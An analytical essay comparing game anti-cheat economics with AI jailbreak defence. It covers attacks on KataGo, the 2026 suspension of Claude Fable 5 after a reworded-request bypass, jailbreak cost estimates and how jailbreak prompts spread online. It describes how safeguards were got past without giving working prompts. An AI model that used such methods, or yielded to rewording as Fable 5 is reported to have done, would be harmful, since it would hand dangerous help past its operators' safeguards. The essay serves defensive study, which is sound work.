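Researchers have run that longer test on KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, capture each other's stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board. KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself. It uses a neural network to suggest moves and judge positions, then searches ahead. Search is measured in *visits*, and KataGo needs only about 64 per move to play better than any human.

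A Go program that resists attack should be easy to build. An attacker can only make legal moves, the program is already far better than people, and every game it trains on is a contest. The program also has no innocent users whose requests it might wrongly refuse.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. In Go, a player with nothing left to gain can pass, and two passes in a row end the game. The attacker's first trick was to get KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use, then pass too and win. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search.

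The researchers fixed this by preventing KataGo from passing until a pass couldn't change the result. They found that this rule had almost no effect on KataGo's strength, and it removed the vulnerability completely, much like a patch for a bug that developers have located in a game.

They then trained an attacker against the repaired program. It found a different weakness, which it exploits by luring KataGo into building a ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the whole ring. KataGo wrongly judges the ring to be safe until it is too late. This attacker won all 1,048 games when the repaired KataGo played without search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. It otherwise plays so badly that it loses to human amateurs.

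Nobody could write a simple rule against the ring attack, because whether a ring is safe depends on the stones inside and around it. KataGo's creator, David Wu, instead tried training KataGo on the problem, starting a small fraction of its practice games from positions with such rings from December 2022. By May 2023, the new network beat the original attacker in 94.1% of games even without search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' project website. After more training, the attacker moved the ring from the corner of the board to the middle of one side and won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

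In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against newly trained attackers. The first was Wu's approach, since extended to more positions. The second was *iterated adversarial training*, where attacker and defender take turns learning from each other. In each of nine rounds, KataGo played 18% of its practice games against the latest attacker. The third replaced KataGo's kind of neural network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

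| Defence | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing, 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on more positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
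| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, final attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

These rates don't form a neat trend, because the attackers had different amounts of training and KataGo had different amounts of search. For instance, *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the December 2023 ring attacker's win rate fell to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. But every defence lost to some new attacker often enough to matter, and none of these attackers needed to play Go well.

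The "gift" attack exploited an entirely new weakness. KataGo gives away two stones, expecting to recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The attacker's training took only 6% as much computing as KataGo's. More search largely prevents this blunder, probably because KataGo needs to look only a few moves ahead to see it.

After each of the nine rounds of repair, KataGo usually beat the attacker it had just trained against more than 95% of the time, and it kept beating the earlier ones. But the final attacker won 42% of games with 26% as much computing as the defender had used. People can hardly tell one ring attack from the next, and find them all about equally easy to defend against. KataGo evidently learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning to defend against ring attacks in general.

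The repairs did help, however. One attacker that had never played the earlier versions won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The original attack had won nearly every game at 4,096 visits against an unrepaired KataGo. Training KataGo to resist known attacks also took relatively little computing. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks used 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues suggest reducing the computing needed to find attacks, so that a defender can train against many more of them, or updating the defender while the attacker is still learning.

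### KataGo since 2024

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the two kinds of network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. In tests on 24 existing games played by the original ring attacker, the probability of a successful attack fell from 70% with an ordinary network to 24% with the combined one. The repair also made the system a stronger player in normal games.

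But nobody trained a new attacker against the mixed network in that test. The pure vision transformer had also looked fairly safe at first, losing only 2.5% of games to the original attacker at 512 visits, but it lost 78% to a retrained attacker even at 65,536 visits. The result for the mixed network is encouraging, but it can't be compared with the win rates in the table.

KataGo adopted a transformer design in 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports stronger play and fewer mistakes in complicated fights, but gives no results against trained attackers.

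In Go Magic's March 2026 interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of ring positions it used to get wrong, because it has seen many more examples. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved. The rings vary in size, in the spaces they enclose and in the groups they are fighting, which creates far too many combinations to add by hand, though a person can often learn the idea from a few examples.

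An attacker who finds one of a model's rare mistakes can keep returning to it, so correct judgments in the vast majority of cases give an AI company less assurance than they would if requests arrived at random. KataGo's attackers had the advantage of being able to query a frozen copy of the network as often as they liked, whereas the operator of a hosted model can limit attempts, watch for them and change the model before an attacker finishes.

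### Repairs that become the next target

Attackers adapt even when the repair is ordinary program code. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), some AI agents wrote attacks on a humanoid robot's software while others wrote defences. The defenders added a check that the robot's reported position was plausible and a limit on how fast that position could change. A later attack reported false progress at a speed just under the limit.

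The robot completed its mission in all eight runs with defences and no attack, so the defences seemed harmless. It failed in 30 of the 40 runs with attacks and no defence. The researchers then ran attacks and defences together 120 times. In 90 of those runs, the attack had already worked on the undefended robot, and the defences prevented failure in only 11 of the 90.

The other 30 runs should have been easy, because the undefended robot had survived those attacks. The published totals imply that the defended robot completed its mission in only 14 of them. Some of the failures may be due to chance, but they also suggest that a defence can do damage when an attack triggers it, which testing a repair only on normal use would miss.

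*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that attacks AI agents with prompt injections, makes a related argument about detectors. Each time a developer trains a detector on the injections that got past it, the benchmark can search for new ones that get past the improved detector. The two defences that held up best restrict where an agent can get the details of an action, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. Under such a rule, an agent paying a bill might take the account number only from the user's saved contacts, so a false number on a web page would have no effect, however persuasive the text was.

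A rule such as "Never pay an account the user hasn't saved" is closer to KataGo's rule about passing than to its training on ring-shaped groups. It works because the operator can state exactly what must never happen. No equally exact rule separates a dangerous chemistry answer from a useful one.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic had to repair a model's safeguards in public, under orders from a government. It released Claude Fable 5 for general use on June 9. It also provided the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5, to a small number of trusted organisations that defend software. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Anyone who got past Fable 5's safeguards could therefore use a model that was very capable at hacking.

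Within days, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny published screenshots of answers on subjects including cybersecurity and explosives, along with what appeared to be the model's internal instructions. Anthropic replied that Pliny had coaxed the model past its own refusals, which is possible with nearly all language models, but had not defeated the separate classifiers that guard against the most dangerous uses. The company also said that a wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had got past those safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content.

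The distinction is fair, but it set a demanding standard for what counts as a jailbreak, and Anthropic was judging evidence against its own product. Nobody else could settle the question from screenshots alone.

A separate report caused the suspension. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a US government directive that barred foreign nationals anywhere from using either model. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

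Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, had a script send Fable 5 a short message about once a minute that evening. The last reply came just before 9:58 p.m., and a minute later the service returned a message to use an older model. Anthropic had taken about four and a half hours to recall a product used around the world.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that day, objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. The company understood that the bypass was essentially a request for the model to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able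 to block unsafe releases, but said they should do so through a transparent legal process. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, the whole industry would have to stop releasing new ones.

Some outside experts agreed. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and said Anthropic wasn't paying her. In passages Willison quotes, she called the behaviour ordinary defensive work, because people who protect software need a model to find a flaw, fix it and test the fix. She argued that removing that ability would make the model worse at repairing code. Willison was equally critical and worried that officials might ban any model able to help secure software.

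The case for caution is stronger than these critics allow. Fable 5 refused a direct request to review the code for security problems, then did much of the same work when the researchers described it differently. A safeguard that depends so much on wording might also fail when the stakes are higher, and officials had seen the model in public use for only three days. But the directive gave no reasoning that outsiders could check. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI. Willison quoted an Axios report in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that a change in Anthropic's attitude might be enough to resolve the dispute.

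Over the next two weeks, Anthropic examined the report with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier to block the technique. On June 26 the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to service on July 1.

Anthropic reported its results the day before the return. Several weaker models had found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single demonstration. The new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and what got through wasn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic said that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

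The block rate applies only to the technique in the report. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who kept trying would have an even chance of succeeding within 69 attempts, though the operator might notice the blocked attempts first. Anthropic didn't publish a block rate for close variants, which a defender would want to know given the experience with KataGo.

Moussouris's warning also proved partly right, because the classifier that got the model back into service flagged more harmless coding requests. The repair probably improved security only slightly, since by Anthropic's own account the bypass had reached only into the safety margin.

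### When a quick repair is enough

A quick repair does most damage to people who need an exploit to keep working. Suppose every patch breaks a cheat, the operator releases one every P days, and the seller needs D days to restore the cheat. The fraction of the time it works is

1 − D/P

as long as D is less than P. If the seller needs four days, a patch every four weeks leaves the cheat working 86% of the time, and a weekly patch leaves it working 43% of the time. A customer who wants to climb a ranking over several weeks may decide that this isn't worth paying for. The operator can't shorten P indefinitely, though, because each patch is another chance to break the game.

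Some misuse of AI models is similar. A criminal who uses a jailbroken model to write scam messages every day, or to guide a long attack on a company's network, needs the jailbreak to keep working. Anthropic's defences rely partly on interrupting such people. It made jailbreaks hard to find, monitored for successful ones, and began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate them. A repair within a day or two could stop a campaign before it achieves much, even if the attacker eventually finds another jailbreak.

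Speed helps far less when a single answer can do the harm. Suppose that, while a jailbreak works, people use it to get a seriously dangerous answer once every ten days on average. If it stays open for t days, the chance of at least one such answer follows the same formula as the chance of finding a rare fault:

1 − exp(−t/10)

The chance is about 83% if the repair takes 18 days and 10% if it takes one. But if attackers find twelve jailbreaks in a year and the operator closes each in a day, the model is exposed for a total of twelve days, and the chance rises to 70%.

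An attacker can start using a jailbreak as soon as they find it, which may be long before the operator hears of it. CCP took years to find the exploit that gave players free minerals in *EVE Online*, even with complaints from other players. Someone who wants one dangerous answer from a model has no reason to complain, publish screenshots or come back the next day, so the operator may never learn of the jailbreak.

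## Making attacks cost more

An operator that can't prevent every exploit or fix every one in time can still try to make exploits so expensive that fewer people use them. Online games are a good place to check whether this works, because cheat sellers publish their prices.

### What cheats sell for

Collins and colleagues surveyed 80 websites that sell cheats in Europe and North America. The sites sell subscriptions, mostly for $10 to $240 a month, and many take credit cards and post customer reviews. The researchers found no sign of scams or malware on the popular sites, and suggest that selling subscriptions honestly earns more than scamming customers would.

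The sellers don't publish their sales, so the researchers estimated each site's monthly revenue as

monthly visits × share of visitors who buy × average monthly price

The revenue estimate uses visit counts from a web-traffic service and assumes that between 0.7% and 4% of visitors buy, which is typical of online shops. This gives 30,000 to 174,000 customers a month and total revenue of $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year. The nearly sixfold range in revenue comes entirely from the range of assumed purchase rates.

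The lower end is probably too low. Payment records from a lawsuit showed that one seller had sold 5,848 cheats for the game *Destiny 2* in 19 months, more than the model's maximum of 3,699. The researchers also counted 1,188 active customers in a smaller seller's chat group, but they compared this with a range of 1,045 to 5,971 calculated for a much busier site. The smaller site's own traffic of 31,100 visits a month gives a range of 218 to 1,244, so its count is close to the maximum. Two sellers are too few to settle the matter, and both may be unusually successful. In a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, Collins and colleagues gave only the upper figure, 174,000 people.

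### Fourteen tests in eleven games

The researchers found that cheats cost more for better-defended games, but this finding depends on how they measured the defences of the 11 shooters they studied. They devised 14 tests based on techniques that cheats use, such as altering a game's files or adding code to the running game. They ran each test both in the menu and during matches, and gave the anti-cheat up to two full matches to react. They then ranked the games by how many attempts the anti-cheat stopped and how severely it punished them.

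They compared the cheats' reliability using the same 37 days of sellers' status reports that showed the effect of the patches to *The Finals*. A cheat's *uptime* is the share of that time its seller listed it as working.

| Game, strongest anti-cheat first | Where the anti-cheat runs | Average uptime of cheats | Cheats monitored |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Valorant* | Kernel, from start-up | 50% | 17 |
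| *Fortnite* | Kernel | 69.8% | 29 |
| *Battlefield 2042* | Kernel | 87.7% | 9 |
| *Rainbow Six Siege* | Kernel | 83.3% | 16 |
| *The Finals* | Kernel | 83.4% | 17 |
| *Overwatch 2* | User mode | 73.8% | 10 |
| *Apex Legends* | Kernel | 77.2% | 25 |
| *Call of Duty: Warzone* | Kernel | 72.4% | 15 |
| *Counter-Strike 2* (tied with the next) | User mode | 86.2% | 11 |
| *Team Fortress 2* | User mode | 100% | 1 |
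| *Battlefield 1* | No separate program on the player's computer | 98% | 3 |

Kernel access doesn't guarantee a strong defence. *Warzone*'s anti-cheat runs in the kernel and detected none of the kernel-level tests, while *Overwatch 2* did better without kernel access, partly because it banned accounts for fairly minor offences.

Low uptime raises the cost of each day a cheat works, even if its monthly price stays the same. If a *Valorant* cheat and a *Counter-Strike 2* cheat both cost $60 a month, a buyer pays $4 for each day the *Valorant* cheat works and about $2.32 for each day the *Counter-Strike 2* cheat works.

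The prices differ, however. The researchers averaged the prices for each game across 21 sites and compared the averages with the ranking. Correlations range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Stronger anti-cheat went with higher prices (0.948) and lower uptime (−0.765). A game's popularity had almost no correlation with the price of its cheats (−0.101), so sellers weren't just charging more where they had more potential customers.

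### How far to trust the correlations

With only 11 games, the usual formula gives a 95% range of about 0.81 to 0.99 for the price correlation and about −0.94 to −0.31 for uptime. Even these ranges are too narrow, because the formula assumes the games are independent cases. *Fortnite*, *The Finals* and *Apex Legends* all use the same commercial anti-cheat, with different settings, and *Counter-Strike 2* and *Team Fortress 2* share another.

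The uptime result depends heavily on the games at the top and bottom of the ranking. Among the six in the middle, from *Battlefield 2042* to *Warzone*, cheats for the better-defended games tended to work *more* of the time. The figure for *Team Fortress 2* comes from a single cheat.

The price correlation is stronger, but it is based on averages. The researchers first tried individual prices, but differences between sites obscured the pattern. Two of the 21 sites charged a single price for everything they sold for these games, while another charged from $22 to $254. A buyer who shops around may therefore pay a much smaller premium for a well-defended game than the averages suggest.

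The researchers also designed the tests and made the ranking themselves. For ethical reasons, they didn't buy real cheats, so an anti-cheat that mainly recognises known cheats would have scored too low. They left out server-side detection too, although *Counter-Strike 2* and *Battlefield 1* reportedly rely on it.

Their table of correlations also contains mistakes, though probably not in the two main results. In the table, the number of cheats on sale correlates at −0.398 with price and 0.358 with anti-cheat strength. That is mathematically impossible for one set of games if price and strength correlate at 0.948. The figures for the age of the game have the same problem, and somebody probably reversed two signs. The researchers published their data, so anyone can redo the calculation.

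Strong anti-cheat probably still raises prices, because a seller who has to do more work to keep a cheat running needs to charge more for it. But in every game except *Rainbow Six Siege*, even *Valorant*, at least one monitored cheat stayed up for the entire 37 days, so a customer who picked the right seller had no interruption.

### Bans as a cost of experimenting

Banning cheaters makes new cheats more expensive to develop. Cheat developers have to experiment to learn what an anti-cheat detects, and each attempt can get the account they are using banned. *Overwatch 2* requires a new phone number for each account. Some games also record serial numbers from a computer's parts and ban the machine, so opening another account isn't enough.

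The average cost of finding an exploit by repeated attempts is

(cost of an attempt + chance of a ban × cost of a ban) ÷ chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose an attempt takes $1 worth of time and one in 200 succeeds. Without bans, a successful exploit costs $200 on average. If 5% of attempts lead to a ban that costs $100 to get around, each attempt costs an average of $6 and a successful exploit costs $1,200, six times as much, even though the success rate hasn't changed.

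The operator of a hosted model can use the same method. OpenAI applies stricter safeguards to accounts it considers higher risk, which makes further attempts from those accounts less likely to succeed. But a ban does little to hinder an attacker who can open a new account for free, and it has no effect while they practise on an open-weight model.

Collins and colleagues also describe a defence aimed at cheat sellers' economies of scale. The operator gives each player a slightly different build of the game and replaces it at intervals. A cheat that looks for a value in a particular place in memory then works only on some copies. The seller has to adapt the cheat to each build or write a more sophisticated one that works on all of them, and both take time.

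An AI operator could likewise vary its classifiers between accounts, so that a published jailbreak fails for many of the people who copy it. This wouldn't stop someone who finds a jailbreak on their own account and uses it there.

### Cheats that leave the computer

As anti-cheats gained control of the player's computer, some cheat makers moved to separate hardware. By August 2025, anti-cheats were checking the devices attached to a computer and disabling any that looked like known cheat hardware. Cheat makers responded by disguising their devices as ordinary parts, such as network cards. Anti-cheats then began testing whether a supposed network card behaved like one.

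Aimbots that use computer vision on a second machine are harder to block, because anti-cheat software can't hide the screen from the player. The game's operator has to look for suspicious aim instead.

These cheats are evidence that the defences work, in a limited way. The buyer may have to pay for extra equipment as well as the cheat, and a vision cheat can't reveal an opponent behind a wall because the opponent isn't on the screen.

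### What honest users pay

Measures that make cheats more expensive also burden honest players. Kernel access can cause privacy problems and crashes, and scanning memory for unknown cheats takes processing time and can slow the game. Many players objected when Riot introduced Vanguard, which runs even when nobody is playing *Valorant*.

Anti-cheats also block some legitimate *drivers*, the programs that let Windows use a piece of hardware, because cheat makers exploit flaws in them to get into the kernel. A player who needs one of those drivers has to choose between it and the game. Blocking flawed drivers can also protect players from other attacks. Collins and colleagues list four that criminals had used in attacks and that several anti-cheats block.

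Vanguard's effect on security is harder to judge. It sets a trap for unsigned code in the kernel. Windows would normally treat the trap as tampering and crash the computer, so Vanguard suppresses part of Windows' own protection. Players get a strong defence against cheats, but they have to trust Riot with some of the protection that Microsoft would otherwise provide.

Game companies hold back from some measures against cheating. Requiring special security hardware would make cheating harder, but people without it couldn't play.

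Defenses against attacks on AI models hurt honest users mainly by blocking things they need. Anthropic blocks Fable 5 from helping with penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to break into its systems and find the weaknesses. This is ordinary work for security professionals, but their requests look like an attacker's. Anthropic says it expects to keep blocking these requests until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.

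### Ten minutes and seven hours

No comparable public price list exists for jailbreaks, so testers usually measure effort. Davies's figures of 10 minutes and seven hours are the times his team took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two models released six months apart, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government called the change "a roughly 40-fold improvement".

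That description is too generous, because the experts broke the older model with an attack that was already public. The ten minutes they took to find and apply it don't include the hours its inventor spent. For the newer model, they had to invent an attack, which took seven hours. If the original inventor also needed seven hours, the two models were equally hard to break from scratch, and the improvement was only that a known vulnerability had been closed. Closing it still helps, since most people can only copy attacks, but it doesn't make inventing a new one 40 times harder.

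The comparison also uses only one search per model. If finding a jailbreak is as random as finding a rare fault in the lottery model, a single search that took seven hours gives a 95% confidence interval for the true average of about two to 280 hours.

Davies calls expert time a "pretty rough" measure. It leaves out machine time, for example. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes his team using an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts. Testers who work with a company presumably don't have to worry about being banned. A real attacker might therefore need more than seven hours, and the institute expects a novice would need far longer.

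Some of the gaps Davies reported between subjects arise because certain classifiers cover only one subject. Subjects with few harmless uses are also easier to defend, because blocking them inconveniences fewer people. Results from a public contest fit his view that investment matters more than a model's general ability. Scores on a hard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack (R² = 0.097), so companies can't count on smarter models to be harder to attack.

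Figures from 2026 suggest that stronger protection has spread beyond biology. In the spring, the institute took about six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for hacking requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including tasks with many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

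For the next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 processor-hours, or about 80 years on a single processor, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The institute still found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent. OpenAI fixed the ones it was told about, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

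### A price in dollars

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak in four leading models. The team, which works with the research nonprofit FAR.AI, collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and used software to combine them at random into 1,000 attacks. Experts then assembled another 500 from the same blocks. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

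| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 assembled by experts | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference against the two weaker models. About one in 16 random attacks was universal against Grok 4.5, compared with more than three in four of the attacks that experts assembled. Grok 4.5 improved on the earlier Grok 4.3 in only one of the five areas, biology, where ten of the experts' attacks were universal against Grok 4.3 and none were against Grok 4.5.

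The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound. Someone using the same toolkit would probably have to spend at least that much, and might never succeed. The figure is weak evidence about other kinds of attacker, because Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust an attack based on the model's answers. Human experts adjust their attacks all the time, and so do some automated methods, including the one the AI Security Institute announced in February. This may explain how the institute broke GPT-5.6 within hours when the toolkit couldn't break it at all, though OpenAI had also fixed the reported jailbreaks by then.

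Making jailbreaks very expensive doesn't help if the model answers dangerous requests without one. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. The other 34% needed no jailbreak. Buyers of safeguards, and governments that set standards for them, should ask for both the cost of a jailbreak and the refusal rate without one.

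### Whom a higher price deters

A game benefits from every cheater it deters. If 1% of players cheat, about 9.6% of ten-player matches include at least one cheater. If higher prices cut the share of players who cheat to 0.5%, about 4.9% of matches include one. Honest players still meet a cheater sometimes, but they can start another match.

Deterring most attackers may achieve much less when a single success could kill thousands of people. Suppose 1,000 people want a model's help with such an attack, and each has an independent 1% chance of getting that help and succeeding. Someone will almost certainly succeed. If a higher price deters 900 of them, the chance that at least one of the remaining 100 succeeds is still 63%. That chance falls below 10% only if the price deters at least 990.

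Even that is optimistic, because the people who carry on despite the price will tend to have more money, skill and patience than those who give up. If the remaining 100 each had a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be over 99%.

Attackers can also share the cost. A jailbreak that cost $14,000 to find costs $14 each if 1,000 people split the cost, much as a cheat seller spreads development costs over many subscribers. The operator is more likely to notice and block a shared jailbreak, but some people may get what they want before that happens.

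Attackers can also switch models more easily than cheaters can switch games. A cheap cheat for *Counter-Strike 2* is no use to someone who wants a high rank in *Valorant*, so Riot benefits from its own spending on anti-cheat. But someone who wants instructions for a weapon doesn't care which model provides them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues that security therefore depends on the weakest models within reach. If all four models in the table could help equally well, an attacker would pay $58, however much Anthropic and OpenAI had spent on safeguards.

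The main reply is that a safeguard can save lives without stopping every attacker. The UK AI Security Institute accepts that safeguards won't prevent all misuse, because it keeps getting cheaper to build a model with any given ability. But strong safeguards on the most capable models delay when dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available. Governments and companies can use this delay, which the institute calls an "adaptation buffer", to strengthen their defences, for instance by fixing software flaws before many criminals can find them.

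Requiring more skill from attackers may matter even more than requiring more time. To build a weapon with help from a well-defended model, someone must want to cause mass deaths, be able to do the practical work, and be able to invent a jailbreak or find one that still works. Few people are likely to meet all three conditions. If only one in 100 would-be attackers can get past the safeguards, the 1,000 in the example are reduced to ten.

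OpenAI makes a related argument, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-5.6*, that severe harm takes "a chain of successful steps" and safeguards put obstacles throughout it. If an attack has four steps and each has a 50% chance of success, the attack succeeds about 6% of the time. Cutting one step's chance to 10% reduces that to about 1%. This is a good reason to keep safeguards that attackers can sometimes beat, as long as beating one doesn't make the others easier to beat.

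People can sometimes buy skill, which weakens this reply. People who buy game cheats, for example, rent the work of someone who understands the Windows kernel. A similar trade in jailbreaks would remove much of the protection that comes from making them hard to invent.

Sellers of game cheats depend on thousands of customers, and in most countries their business isn't a crime. A seller of jailbreaks for biological weapons would have very few customers, any of whom might be an undercover police officer, and would risk a long prison sentence. Jailbreaks for hacking have a much larger potential market, since many criminals could use them to make money. Making jailbreaks require more skill should therefore reduce the number of capable attackers more in biology than in hacking, where attackers without the skill are more likely to find someone selling it.

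## Dealing with the people who find exploits

Some people who find an exploit will sell it no matter what the operator does. Many others would report it if the terms were right, and the operator sets most of those terms.

### Why finders publish or stay quiet

A speedrunner who sets a record with a new glitch has to reveal it on video. Revealing a glitch does its finder little harm if old versions of the game stay playable. But if the developer is still patching the game and players can't refuse the updates, a patch may remove the glitch before its finder completes a good run. That player has a reason to practise in private and publish the glitch together with the record, though somebody else may find it in the meantime and get the credit.

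People who copy items or sell cheats have no record to prove, and their exploit loses its value once the operator learns of it. Keeping quiet is worth roughly

daily income × days the exploit will keep working

Quick patches make a bounty more attractive without raising it. A cheat seller who earns $500 a day from a flaw and expects it to last 60 days stands to make $30,000 by keeping it secret, so a $5,000 bounty won't persuade the seller to report it. If frequent patches cut the flaw's expected life to ten days, keeping it secret is worth only $5,000, the same as the bounty.

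Groups find it harder to keep a secret because any member can reveal it, and a reward for reporting works if even one member accepts it. If each of 50 people has a 2% chance of revealing an exploit in a given month, the secret has a 36% chance of surviving the month and less than a 1% chance of surviving five.

Money matters less to many of the people who attack AI models. The hobbyists Inie and colleagues interviewed did it mostly for fun and cared about credit. In July 2026 Pliny the Liberator, who had published screenshots of Claude Fable 5's answers the month before, announced a universal jailbreak but withheld the technique. Money was probably not the motive, because the companies that pay most for universal jailbreaks require silence about them. Announcing a jailbreak brings credit, and withholding the technique keeps it from people who would misuse it, but it also prevents everyone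 else from checking the claim. *Wind Waker* players doubted Girtana1's video because they couldn't check it either, and they seem to have been wrong.

### What game operators have tried

Operators most often punish people who use an exploit. CCP banned 134 accounts over the free minerals in *EVE Online*, and Amazon banned more than 1,200 over duplicated goods in *New World*. Bans stop the people who profited, but they can also frighten people who did nothing wrong, which gives them a reason not to report what they found. The *New World* player who accidentally created a lot of fake money asked whether they would get into trouble.

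Leniency can also encourage players to delay reporting. When five *EVE* players reported the faction warfare exploit after using it for two weeks, CCP took their gains and left their accounts open. A player who expects that treatment has little reason to report an exploit on the first day, because waiting adds no penalty and the operator might never notice. An operator could avoid this by promising full forgiveness only to people who report within a day or so.

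Tolerating an exploit works best when it hurts nobody else. *Habitat*'s operators let the doll traders keep their fortune, and the traders spent it on treasure hunts for other players. CCP had little reason to expect the same goodwill from players who were selling their minerals for real money.

Players may also report an exploit without any reward, as several did in *EVE* from 2005 onwards. CCP's staff closed one report because they couldn't reproduce the fault. Paying for more reports would not have helped much while staff were mishandling the ones they already received.

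Bounties attract people with rare skills. In 2020 Riot Games offered up to $100,000 for serious security flaws in Vanguard, its anti-cheat for *Valorant*, while many players were worried about giving it so much control of their computers. The offer targeted flaws that would endanger players, and cheats for *Valorant* stayed on sale. A year later, a player known as t0st, whose skills could also have produced a cheat, took apart the program for *Grand Theft Auto Online* to learn why it loaded so slowly, and published a fix that cut the loading time by about 70%. Rockstar Games confirmed the finding, updated the game and paid $10,000 from a bounty programme it normally reserved for security flaws.

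Some operators consult players before anything goes wrong. Since 2008, *EVE* players have elected a council to advise CCP. Its members see confidential plans, which could be valuable to anyone trading in the game's markets. In 2019 CCP expelled and banned a member it accused of passing on such information, then cleared the member a few weeks later. An operator that shares confidential information with outsiders needs a fair way to investigate leaks.

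### How jailbreaks spread

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced the spread of early jailbreaks. They collected 1,405 prompts that 803 user accounts had shared between December 2022 and December 2023, then grouped those with similar wording into families. Most of the accounts (632) shared only one prompt, but 28 kept sharing prompts for more than 100 days. The busiest account posted 36 prompts on three servers of the chat service Discord over 250 days and quickly adapted them to newer models.

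New families of prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites that collect them an average of 23 days later. One family took far longer, reaching those websites after 109 days and Reddit after 142. Comments on Discord suggest the delay was deliberate, because users had asked each other not to post the prompts publicly for fear of detection.

About 91% of the prompt families had fewer than nine prompts, and on average two accounts shared each of these over 42 days. The 11 larger families lasted 208 days and involved 24 accounts on average. Shen and colleagues suggest that people pass on what works and drop the rest. They could date a prompt only from when it appeared somewhere they were looking, so a family may have circulated in private for months before they recorded it.

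These habits were changing by the end of the study. From September 2023, about three quarters of new jailbreak prompts came from websites, which often packaged them with a model so that visitors could use them immediately.

In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) collected 198 attacks from a later period, January to May 2025. Of these, 85 came from Discord, 62 from Reddit, 36 from GitHub and 15 from other forums. They tried each attack in 71 altered forms on nine commercial models. Only 2% of attempts produced harmful content, though the rate was slightly higher for attacks from Discord, at 2.8%. Few of the alterations worked well across different companies' models. The data are a snapshot, so they don't show whether jailbreaks now spread faster than they did in 2023.

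None of the 198 attacks reached the high-risk band, which Gasmi and colleagues take as a sign that severe attacks are rare in public forums. Their scoring makes this conclusion weaker than it looks. They scored each attack as

0.33 × harm + 0.33 × sophistication + 0.33 × community adoption

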